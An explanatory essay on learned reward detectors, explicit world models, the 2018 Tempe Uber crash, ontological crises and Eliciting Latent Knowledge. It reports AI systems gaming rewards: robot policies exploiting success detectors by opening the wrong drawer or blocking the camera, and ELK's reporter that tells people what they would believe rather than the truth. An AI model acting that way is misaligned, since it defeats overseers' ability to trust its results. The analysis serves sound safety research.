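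A threshold helps when the detector is less confident about its false successes than its true ones. In the experiment with 24 noise patterns, Robometer's scores passed the threshold of 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of successes. At a threshold of 0.7, wrong-drawer failures still passed more often than successes. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either. In the study with the second initial policy, success had risen by 3.1 points halfway through training, but wrong-drawer failures had already risen by 2.0. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8.

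An ensemble combines several detectors in the hope that they make different mistakes. Thomas Coste and others reported in 2024 that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. An ensemble would probably not have helped much here, because the two detectors shared an error. RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer failures a mean score of .95, compared with .79 across all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's gives .78 for wrong-drawer failures and about .56 overall, so the combined reward would still fail the check.

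Gumbsch and colleagues improve the detector's instructions instead. They start from 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts. A second vision-language model then rewrites the instruction, and the system keeps each new version that improves this score:

> share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

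The small weight penalises false successes heavily, but it also rewards an instruction that rejects everything. That instruction scores 1.00, while one that accepts every real success and 2 per cent of the unfinished clips scores 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. Their method improved learning in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. But its negative examples are all unfinished versions of the right task, so they wouldn't teach a detector to reject the wrong drawer.

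Examples of failure also matter when researchers train the detector itself. Most recordings of robots show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. On a five-point scale, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 0.85 with these examples and 1.45 without them. Schroeder and colleagues generated failures by inserting random actions into successful attempts in simulation. A version of SOLE-R1 trained without these failures was much easier to exploit, even though its training still included videos that ran partly in reverse.

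RoboReward-8B had been trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but it still couldn't tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples in which a robot does the same thing to a different object in the same scene. In one control experiment, they trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts, some made by policies already trained against learned rewards. Training policies on this classifier raised their success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further improvement. This approach requires a lot of labelling, because each classifier works for only one task.

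### What changes with explicit objects?

With a structured state, the reward can depend on the middle drawer alone. The upper drawer has its own variable, so opening it earns no reward, however much the video resembles success. Similarly, if the state includes the three-dimensional positions of the hand and the object, it can distinguish a hand that is holding the object from one that is far from it but in front of the camera.

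In a real kitchen, those positions have to come from grounding, which the robot's movements can also affect. Suppose the robot identifies drawers by counting down from the highest one it can see. When its elbow hides the top drawer, it counts the bottom drawer as the second and labels it "middle". Opening the bottom drawer then makes open(middle drawer) true in the model. If the robot learns from that reward, attempts with the elbow in the way will score above average and become more common.

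Dharna and colleagues describe a similar shift in an agent rewarded for seeing new screens in *Pokémon Red*. It stayed in the first town to watch animated flowers and water. They note that an agent that observed only whether flowers were present, without the pixels, could not have exploited the animation this way, but it might have found another source of novelty in its new observations.

Even so, the error about the elbow is easier to find and fix than Robometer's. A developer can test the drawer labels on pictures taken with the arm in different places, without judging whole attempts. The world model can also include the rule that drawers don't change places, so a drawer labelled "bottom" a second ago can't become "middle" because an arm has moved. A detector that produces only one score for the whole video has no obvious place for such a rule.

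A well-grounded predicate can still be a poor reward if success is rare. Suppose the detector reports open(middle drawer) in 90 per cent of successes, 5 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and 1 per cent of other failures. Very strong optimisation of this true-or-false reward leaves only the attempts that the detector accepts. The result depends on how skilled the robot was before training:

| | Some skill: before → after (%) | Little skill: before → after (%) |
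|---|---|---|
| Success | 17 → 92 | 1 → 37 |
| Wrong drawer | 14 → 4 | 14 → 29 |
| Other failure | 69 → 4 | 85 → 35 |

The detector is equally accurate on each kind of attempt in both columns, but the less skilled robot doubles its rate of wrong-drawer failures. Teaching that robot with a few demonstrations before using the detector as a reward could therefore prevent more mistakes than modestly improving the detector.

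## What goes wrong when the model lacks a category it needs?

A kitchen robot can detect every drawer correctly and still fail because its ontology leaves out something that matters. Suppose some drawers have a magnetic child lock hidden behind the front panel, but the robot's ontology includes only drawers and handles, not locks. Over several weeks, the robot pulls the middle drawer ten times. The drawer opens six times and stays shut four times.

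Wrong facts and wrong rules are easier to find than a missing category. If the model contains holding(middle handle) when the hand has closed on air, a person watching the robot can see the mistake. If a rule predicts that each pull opens the drawer by 10 centimetres and it opens by 5, a replay check shows an error at every pull. When the model leaves out the lock, every fact in it is still true, and the rule for pulling is right whenever the lock is off. A replay check shows the four failures, but the model cannot represent their cause. Someone repairing it would probably blame the grip, or change the rule so that a pull works 60 per cent of the time.

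Querying the model doesn't reveal the missing category, because queries have to use the model's vocabulary. Nobody can look up locked(middle drawer) in a model without locks. And if the drawer happened to be unlocked during all ten pulls, the replay check would show no errors.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's records.

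Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that kind of object and from the places where the sensors had already detected it (its tracking history). The typical goal of a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along the lane.

When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

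It never gave the woman that label:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
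| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

Each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road. None of the predicted paths crossed the road.

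The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the software to wait one second in such emergencies because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

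Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on braking. At 1.2 seconds, it had 22 metres left and needed at least 27. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would therefore have left enough room to stop.

The missing category was the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, whereas the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" were factual errors and discarding the history was a bad rule. Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing this way, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but nobody had added this goal to the software's list.

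The missing goal was one of several failures. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

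### What the labels made possible afterwards

The explicit labels let investigators work out which step had failed at each moment, though they didn't prevent the crash. Uber could then fix each step separately. It added crossing anywhere to the goals the system could assign to pedestrians, kept an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second wait. It also let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

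Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had just studied, so the result is weak evidence about other missing goals. Keeping each object's history is the more general fix, because it also helps with objects that fit none of the labels.

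Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, argues for such labels using a simpler failure, a self-driving vehicle that doesn't move at a green light. The software may have missed the signal, misread its colour, predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made a bad decision. If engineers can read these intermediate predictions, they can find the faulty one and test a correction. With a single undivided network, they can only collect more data, retrain it and hope that this fixes the fault. Bagnell, who writes for the self-driving company Aurora, adds that the divisions in a system must be "at the right joints". Uber's software had a division in the wrong place, because an object's history depended on its label.

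Bagnell also illustrates the limits of this kind of inspection with a driver who remembers thinking the light was red but can't explain why. The Tempe records similarly show that the label kept switching between "vehicle" and "other", but they don't show why, because the reason lies inside the classifier.

### Learned models with explicit objects

Driving companies now rely more on large learned models, but several still represent objects explicitly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned vectors, which can carry details that nobody has named. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these explicit outputs to check planned paths, run realistic simulations efficiently and score the car's driving. A separate layer in the car checks the paths the learned model proposes.

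Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends replacing many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for cars, with a few large models that learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". But Waymo rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands, because people can't easily tell how it reaches a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gives a similar warning that even the best models still hallucinate.

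Waymo's object representations may also be harder to read than Uber's were. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's model learns how to represent each object. The article's author suspects that it works like a system in a 2024 Waymo paper, which divides a scene into objects but describes each one with a learned vector. With such a vector, programmers don't have to list the attributes in advance, but an inspector can't read them directly.

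Other companies pair learned driving with conventional rules. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end learned system that runs alongside a "classical safety stack" in a Mercedes-Benz car. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, adds rule-based guardrails to its learned modules. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super outputs a written explanation with each planned path, to help engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The explanation may not give the real cause, as with a language model's comments on its targets.

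In an example from Waymo, a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes beside it are clear. A check that considers only positions and lanes would approve driving past. Waymo's vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The learned part can therefore fill a gap in the explicit part, which can in turn catch dangerous paths from the learned part. Waymo reports over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Neither of its posts compares the system with a version that lacks explicit objects, so how much those objects contribute to that record is unknown.

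### The qualification problem

After the crash, Uber added one exception to its assumptions about where people cross. It could also have added exceptions for people who stop halfway, turn back or chase a dog. The computer scientist John McCarthy called the general difficulty the qualification problem. No practical list of conditions covers everything that could stop a rule from working. For example, to cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another requirement.

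People manage by assuming that nothing unmentioned will interfere. McCarthy illustrates this in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of the same paper, with a puzzle about six people who must cross a river in a boat that seats two. Anyone who solves it assumes the boat doesn't leak, although nothing in the puzzle rules out a leak.

Circumscription, McCarthy's method for formalising such assumptions, treats the objects that can be inferred from the known facts as the only relevant ones. Its conclusions are conjectures, and new facts can overturn them. McCarthy notes that a program could act on one at once, or first look for facts that might change its plan. The kitchen robot could pull the drawer straight away, or first check whether anything is holding it shut.

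No list of categories will be complete, so it matters what a system does with objects that don't fit. Uber's software predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay still, which is a risky default on a road. Predicting that an unknown object will keep moving as it has been is safer and doesn't require a correct label. But the more cautiously a car treats unknown objects, the more often it will brake unnecessarily. After the crash, Uber reported no increase in false alarms from removing the one-second wait, but it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour at the time.

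### Finding a missing distinction

An agent can't list every exception in advance, but it can look for signs that its categories are too coarse. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that does this in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Like Schema, it plans with a program that it writes and checks as it plays. It also keeps notes in ordinary language, where it can record a suspicion before it knows enough to write a rule.

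The agent sorts its observations by object type, action and context. At first, the context is only the types of the neighbouring objects. For each combination, the agent counts the effects it has observed, such as "moved" or "no change". The games are deterministic, so the same action in exactly the same situation always has the same effect. If a combination has produced different effects, the agent's description of the situation has probably left something out.

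In one of the paper's examples, a player tries to move right ten times. It moves six times and stays put four times. The agent measures how mixed these results are by their entropy, after adding one to each count so that a few observations don't produce false certainty:

> p(moved) = (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.583
>
> p(stayed) = (4 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.417
>
> entropy = −0.583 log₂ 0.583 − 0.417 log₂ 0.417 = 0.980

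With two possible effects, an entropy of 1 means that they are equally likely, and 0 means that the result is certain. Now suppose the agent takes account of whether there is a wall to the player's right:

| Situation | Moved | Stayed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 | 4 | 0.980 |
| No wall on the right | 6 | 0 | 0.544 |
| Wall on the right | 0 | 4 | 0.650 |

The average entropy after the split, weighted by the number of attempts, is 0.586. The remaining entropy comes from the added counts, and would fall to 0.14 with ten times as many observations. Splitting on an irrelevant distinction doesn't reduce the entropy. If the player had moved on three of five attempts on grey floor and three of five on blue floor, the average after splitting by floor colour would be 0.985.

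The language model proposes distinctions like the wall test, and the software checks them against the record. To pass, each must lower the entropy by at least 0.05 and produce at least one group of three or more observations in which at least 95 per cent show the same effect.

These counts also help separate a missing distinction from a wrong rule. If the program predicts that the player will move left but the player always moves right, the recorded effects are consistent and only the prediction is wrong. Mixed effects suggest missing context, or a type that includes objects with different behaviour, such as movable blocks and fixed walls. Courtis and colleagues caution that hidden information, or confusing two objects between frames, can also produce mixed effects. The agent can therefore use high entropy to locate a problem, but not to identify its cause.

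When exploring, the agent prioritizes combinations it has rarely tried or whose effects are still mixed. In the game DC22, clicking normally moves a set of conveyor bars, but two clicks did nothing. The agent compared them with clicks that had worked and found that the game blocks a click if it would slide a bar out from under the player.

### How much does it help?

Courtis and colleagues report that their system raised Claude Opus 4.8's RHAE on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5's from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent. Much of this gain comes from the program, the planner and the notes. Schema, which has no such table of effects, scored higher with Opus 4.8.

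Courtis and colleagues got a better measure of the table's contribution by removing it. The score with Opus 4.8 fell by 20.24 points, to 58.2 per cent, and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. The reduced version still modelled 96 per cent of the effects it had observed, so its main problem was that it tried too few different things.

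For example, in a game about joining pieces together, the reduced agent kept rearranging the same pieces. At step 928 it noted that one approach had failed even though every piece was in the intended position. By step 972 it was trying that kind of arrangement again. The solution required an interaction with the game's buttons that the agent had not understood and could not discover by rearranging familiar pieces.

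Random exploration was a poor substitute for the table. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66 per cent, the version without the table scored 53, and a version without the table that sometimes tried random objects scored 39. But in seven games the table made no meaningful difference to what the agent tested, and in one of the others the agent spent actions on an uncertainty unrelated to the goal.

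### Chance, rare events and unrecorded effects

Outside such games, mixed results may simply be due to chance. Suppose the drawer has no lock, but its worn handle slips out of the robot's hand at random in 40 per cent of pulls. The entropy stays near 0.97 however many times the robot pulls, and there may be no useful distinction to find. An agent that assumes a distinction must exist could waste a lot of effort looking for it, or settle on a false one. Among 1,000 irrelevant true-or-false features, each equally likely to be true or false at every pull, about two would sort ten pulls perfectly into successes and failures by luck. A single later counterexample refutes such a feature in a deterministic game, but in the kitchen it could be just another slip.

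Courtis and colleagues tested only deterministic games with discrete states and actions. They expect random environments would require probabilistic predictions and a replay check that allows for them. Pedestrians would need to be modelled this way, because two people standing at the same kerb may do different things for reasons no sensor can detect.

Some contradictions are informative even in a noisy world. In Tempe, the label of one object switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" in about a second, and real objects don't change type that quickly. A monitor could have flagged the object as fitting none of the categories and slowed the car without identifying the object.

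The method also needs examples of the exception. An agent in a game can try an untested object with little risk, but a car can't drive at a pedestrian to find out whether they will step into the road. Waymo relies partly on simulations in which other road users react to its car, because it believes that finding every rare case on real roads is impossible. A simulation can produce new combinations of known events, but it may lack the same category that the car's model lacks.

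Finally, an effect can show up as mixed only if the agent records it. Suppose the robot scratches the cabinet in four of its ten pulls, but its state has no variable for scratches. The table then lists "no change" for the cabinet all ten times. The entropy of that entry is as low as ten observations allow, so the agent has no reason to investigate. ARC-AGI-3 agents rarely have this problem, because they receive the full image of the game and a signal when they complete a level. The kitchen robot would need its user to point out the scratches, or a detector already trained to find them.

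## Does a goal keep its meaning when the agent's world model changes?

When an agent adds a category such as locks or scratches, its world model changes, and a goal written for the old model may not fit the new one. Suppose the kitchen robot's goal is to move the middle drawer out by at least 10 centimetres:

> open_cm(middle drawer) ≥ 10

The robot then revises its model to represent each drawer as two parts, a front panel and a box, with separate positions. The old variable no longer exists, so the goal needs a new one. In every drawer the robot has pulled, the panel and the box moved together, so its recordings don't show which part's position the goal should use. But a robot whose goal refers only to the panel could succeed by tearing the panel off the box.

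When an agent's world model changes, its goal may be undefined in the new ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan towards the goal until it has a translation of the goal into the new ontology.

### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the standard example: an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal sounds precise because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also avoids arguments about what people value.

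Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the agent consider only models in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write:

```
def diamond(universe):
    return sum(1 for atom in universe.atoms
               if atom.type == 6
               and [b.type for b in atom.bonds] == [6, 6, 6, 6])
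```

Real carbon atoms have parts that will affect the results of the agent's experiments. According to Arbital, the simplest explanation still open to the agent would probably be that a universe of indivisible atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior in our universe would be hard to predict.

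Allowing the agent to represent nuclei doesn't help if the function stays the same. A universe made of nuclei and electrons contains no objects of type 6, so every plan scores zero there. If the agent gives a probability p to a universe of indivisible atoms, then

> score of a plan = p × (expected diamond in the universe of indivisible atoms)

Since p multiplies every score, its size doesn't affect which plan scores highest. Even if p is one in a billion, the agent chooses its actions entirely by their effects in a universe it considers almost impossible.

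A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Even a sensible rebinding leaves open questions, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, which the original definition doesn't mention. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter. People used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. The answer depends on both facts about brains and what people value.

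A real agent would probably have this problem long before it discovered new physics, because it would find more efficient ways to represent familiar things. The kitchen robot makes this kind of change when it divides drawers into panels and boxes.

This problem involves two separate questions: how to carry a goal from a model that people understand to its replacement, and how to find the intended concept in a model that nobody designed, such as a trained network. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, divides the problem further into problems about the level of detail and problems about context, and argues that the two kinds differ in difficulty and need different methods.

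### Translating the old goal

De Blanc addresses the question of carrying a goal across. The method starts with an old model whose states have utilities and a new model whose states have none. A map φ matches each new state to the old states, with probabilities, and the new state's utility is the average:

> utility(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × utility(old state)

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from old states back to new ones. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts the two maps to reduce the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, without using the names of the states.

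De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs produced this map, with probabilities rounded:

| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
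| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Cell 5 therefore gets the full utility and the other cells get none, as most people would expect.

There is no such obvious answer if the designer instead wanted the agent in the second of the four cells, which is one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, cell 2 is one step from the left end, and cell 3 is two steps from the right end. The map gives cell 2 a utility of 1 and cell 3 a utility of 0.5, whichever distance the designer had in mind.

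De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. It doesn't cover continuous models, new sensors or a change in the length of a time step. De Blanc also describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The paper doesn't work this case out.

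Old categories can also merge. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Greek astronomers, who had different names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognised that both were the same object, now called Venus. After the same discovery, an agent with a utility of 1 for photographing the morning star and 0 for photographing the evening star would have to give one planet both values. It could preserve the distinction by using the time of day, if its new model includes it.

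### What a tie can hide

Suppose the kitchen robot's old model has two states for the glass, intact with utility 1 and broken with utility 0. A better camera lets its new model distinguish four states, and the translation matches them to the old ones like this:

| New state | Probability of matching "intact" | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chipped rim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hairline crack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
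| In pieces | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The robot is now indifferent between chipping the glass and cracking it. A chipped glass may last for years, while a cracked one could break in the user's hand. If asked, the user might rate the chipped glass at 0.8 and the cracked one at 0. The old model didn't distinguish these two states, so the robot can't work out which one the user prefers from the old utilities alone.

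The robot is also indifferent between chipping the glass for certain and a plan that leaves it whole or in pieces with equal probability, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The average treats the chipped glass as if it were either intact or broken and the robot didn't yet know which. But looking more closely at the glass won't settle this, because the user has never decided whether a chip counts as a break.

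Arbital recommends asking the programmers about ambiguous matches rather than averaging over them. This is reasonable for the kitchen robot, which could show the user both glasses. But if the diamond maximiser's goal defines programmers as things made of indivisible atoms, it may no longer be able to identify anyone to ask.

### Finding a concept in a learned model

The translation method requires two models whose states somebody can list. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that a network has learned. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

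Some sequences would look good only because a thief had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such a video accurately, the network presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal activity, but nobody knows where. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore propose training a reporter, an additional component that takes in this activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

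Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point in the room contains the diamond. A human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

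| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes |

They differ only in the last row, and people can't label examples of that kind because the video would fool them too. If people mislabel any of the simpler examples, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

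Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider possible remedies and look for a counterexample to each. One remedy is to prefer simpler reporters. A translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts, while a simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the translation grows longer as the predictor's model moves further from the human one, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, and eventually the simulator is simpler than the translator.

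Another approach is to reward reporters that need less of the predictor's computation. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, without waiting for the video. A bad reporter could do just as well by stopping once it finds that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. If a thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond later, this reporter answers "safe" as soon as the camera is rigged.

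The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then ran a prize for further ideas. Some entries suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a human viewer would find plausible.

These are worst-case arguments. They show that the training methods don't rule out a human simulator, but not that real networks tend to learn one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. But the robot that fooled its evaluators by putting its hand between the camera and an object shows that the concern is practical.

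### When must two models share a concept?

A direct translator can exist only if the predictor's model contains something that corresponds to the diamond. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that this isn't guaranteed, because what people value depends on latent variables in their own models, meaning quantities that they infer but don't observe. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, and in one of them a genocide is taking place outside the pictures. The person will probably rank the worlds about equally, even though they would strongly prefer the one without it. A variable that someone cares about may also correspond to nothing in a better model. For example, someone may want a robot to avoid disturbing the ghost in their house, but an accurate model of the house won't contain a ghost.

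Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a corresponding variable must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same pair of observations with different latent variables. The observations might be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Their theorem uses three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Alice and Bob give the observations the same probabilities | Both predict the gas equally well |
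| Mediation | Given the latent variable, neither observation provides further information about the other | Given the temperature, the particles in one region reveal nothing more about those in the other |
| Redundancy | Either observation alone determines the latent variable | Either region is enough to work out the temperature |

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observations, and each uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

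One direction holds because Bob's variable must contain all the information that the two observations share. Alice can work out her variable from either observation, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable determines it. The other direction holds because Bob can use either observation itself as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

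For the agent that has to control a temperature, this suggests that something in the new model determines the temperature, even if that model doesn't contain atoms, as long as the old and new models make the same predictions about two regions of the gas and the new model explains everything the regions have in common. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

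The conditions can also hold approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and does the same with a second batch. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first result. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. The uncertainty is close to zero for most coins but close to a full bit for coins that are almost fair, so the translation is least reliable near the boundary between the two categories.

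### Do human concepts meet the conditions?

An ordinary concept such as "dog" can be approximately a natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs this way over large groups, because you can learn what dogs are generally like from a random group of 1,000 but not from a single dog. Either of two such groups gives much the same estimate of those properties, and someone who has that estimate learns little more about one group by studying the other.

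A goal usually concerns a particular object, such as the middle drawer. Suppose two cameras photograph it. Either picture shows whether the drawer is open, so the concept "the drawer is open" satisfies redundancy. It fails mediation because the pictures also share the lighting and the position of the glass. A user's concept doesn't have to meet both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable that satisfies mediation always determines one that satisfies redundancy. So if the robot's model accounts for everything the two pictures share, it contains enough information to tell whether the drawer is open.

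Other concepts in the kitchen do not satisfy redundancy. A hairline crack may be visible from only one side of the glass. Neither picture shows who owns the glass, or whether the robot or the cat knocked it over. A robot's model could explain both pictures perfectly without representing any of these facts.

The diamond in the vault is a harder case. Suppose the diamond is missing in only 1 of every 1,000 cases where a camera shows it. Averaged over the situations the model expects, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.011 bits, less than for Carol's coin, so the concept seems to satisfy redundancy very well. But as with learned detectors, a planner can make the rare exception common, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

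### Objections to natural latents

Agreement is a hard condition to meet, because agents usually replace a model after its predictions fail. The agent in the corridor, for example, changed its model after learning that the corridor was longer than it expected. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that a concept will carry over to a new theory where the old theory's predictions were correct.

Approximate agreement may not be enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research programme, describes a million-bit channel. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole message, while the second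 agent's contains nothing.

The post partly repairs the problem by constructing the latents differently, so that the two agents roughly agree on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. The general bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows, however. One commenter questioned whether the example needs repairing, since a short paper that reports a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. That is a good defence of the agents' beliefs, but it doesn't help someone whose goal refers to one of the old divisions.

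*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the broader objection that systems share concepts mainly because they have similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals. In its example, two agents can recolour a 6 by 6 pixel grid. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white border around a black square. Although they see the same grid, the first would probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "middle".

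Wentworth replied that a narrow agent may use only some of the natural concepts in its environment, but that a more capable agent needs nearly all of them. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. He said that a lack of convergence among capable, general-purpose systems with different goals or constraints would count against his view. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that networks' concepts don't seem totally alien, judging by current methods for examining them. This is encouraging about concepts in general, but a user needs to know about the particular concepts in the goal. The kitchen robot is a fairly narrow agent, so even on Wentworth's account it may lack some of the concepts its user relies on.

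### What explicit structure adds, and what it costs

Arbital suggests limiting an agent to models in a language that people know how to read, such as one with objects, causes and categories. The language should still be general enough to describe any environment a computer could simulate. If the agent's best model included diamond as, say, category 803,844, programmers could look for it in the model's list of categories.

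A goal that refers to the category by number would fail when the numbering changed. It is safer to store a description, such as "things bonded to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron", and have a program search for a match after each revision. The drawer goal could become:

> the part that holds the contents has moved out by at least 10 cm

This picks out the box, not the panel. If the search finds two matches or none, the robot can stop and ask. The robot couldn't search an unlabelled vector this way, because it has no list of parts. Causal structure also lets a goal refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds, though a convincing fake causes them too.

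Explicit names can make some failures obvious. If the robot's model is a program and a revision deletes `open_cm`, a goal that uses this variable will produce an error. If the revision keeps the name but assigns it the position of the panel, the goal will change without an error and without anyone editing it. A reviewer therefore has to compare the definitions of the goal's terms, including the grounding code, before and after each revision.

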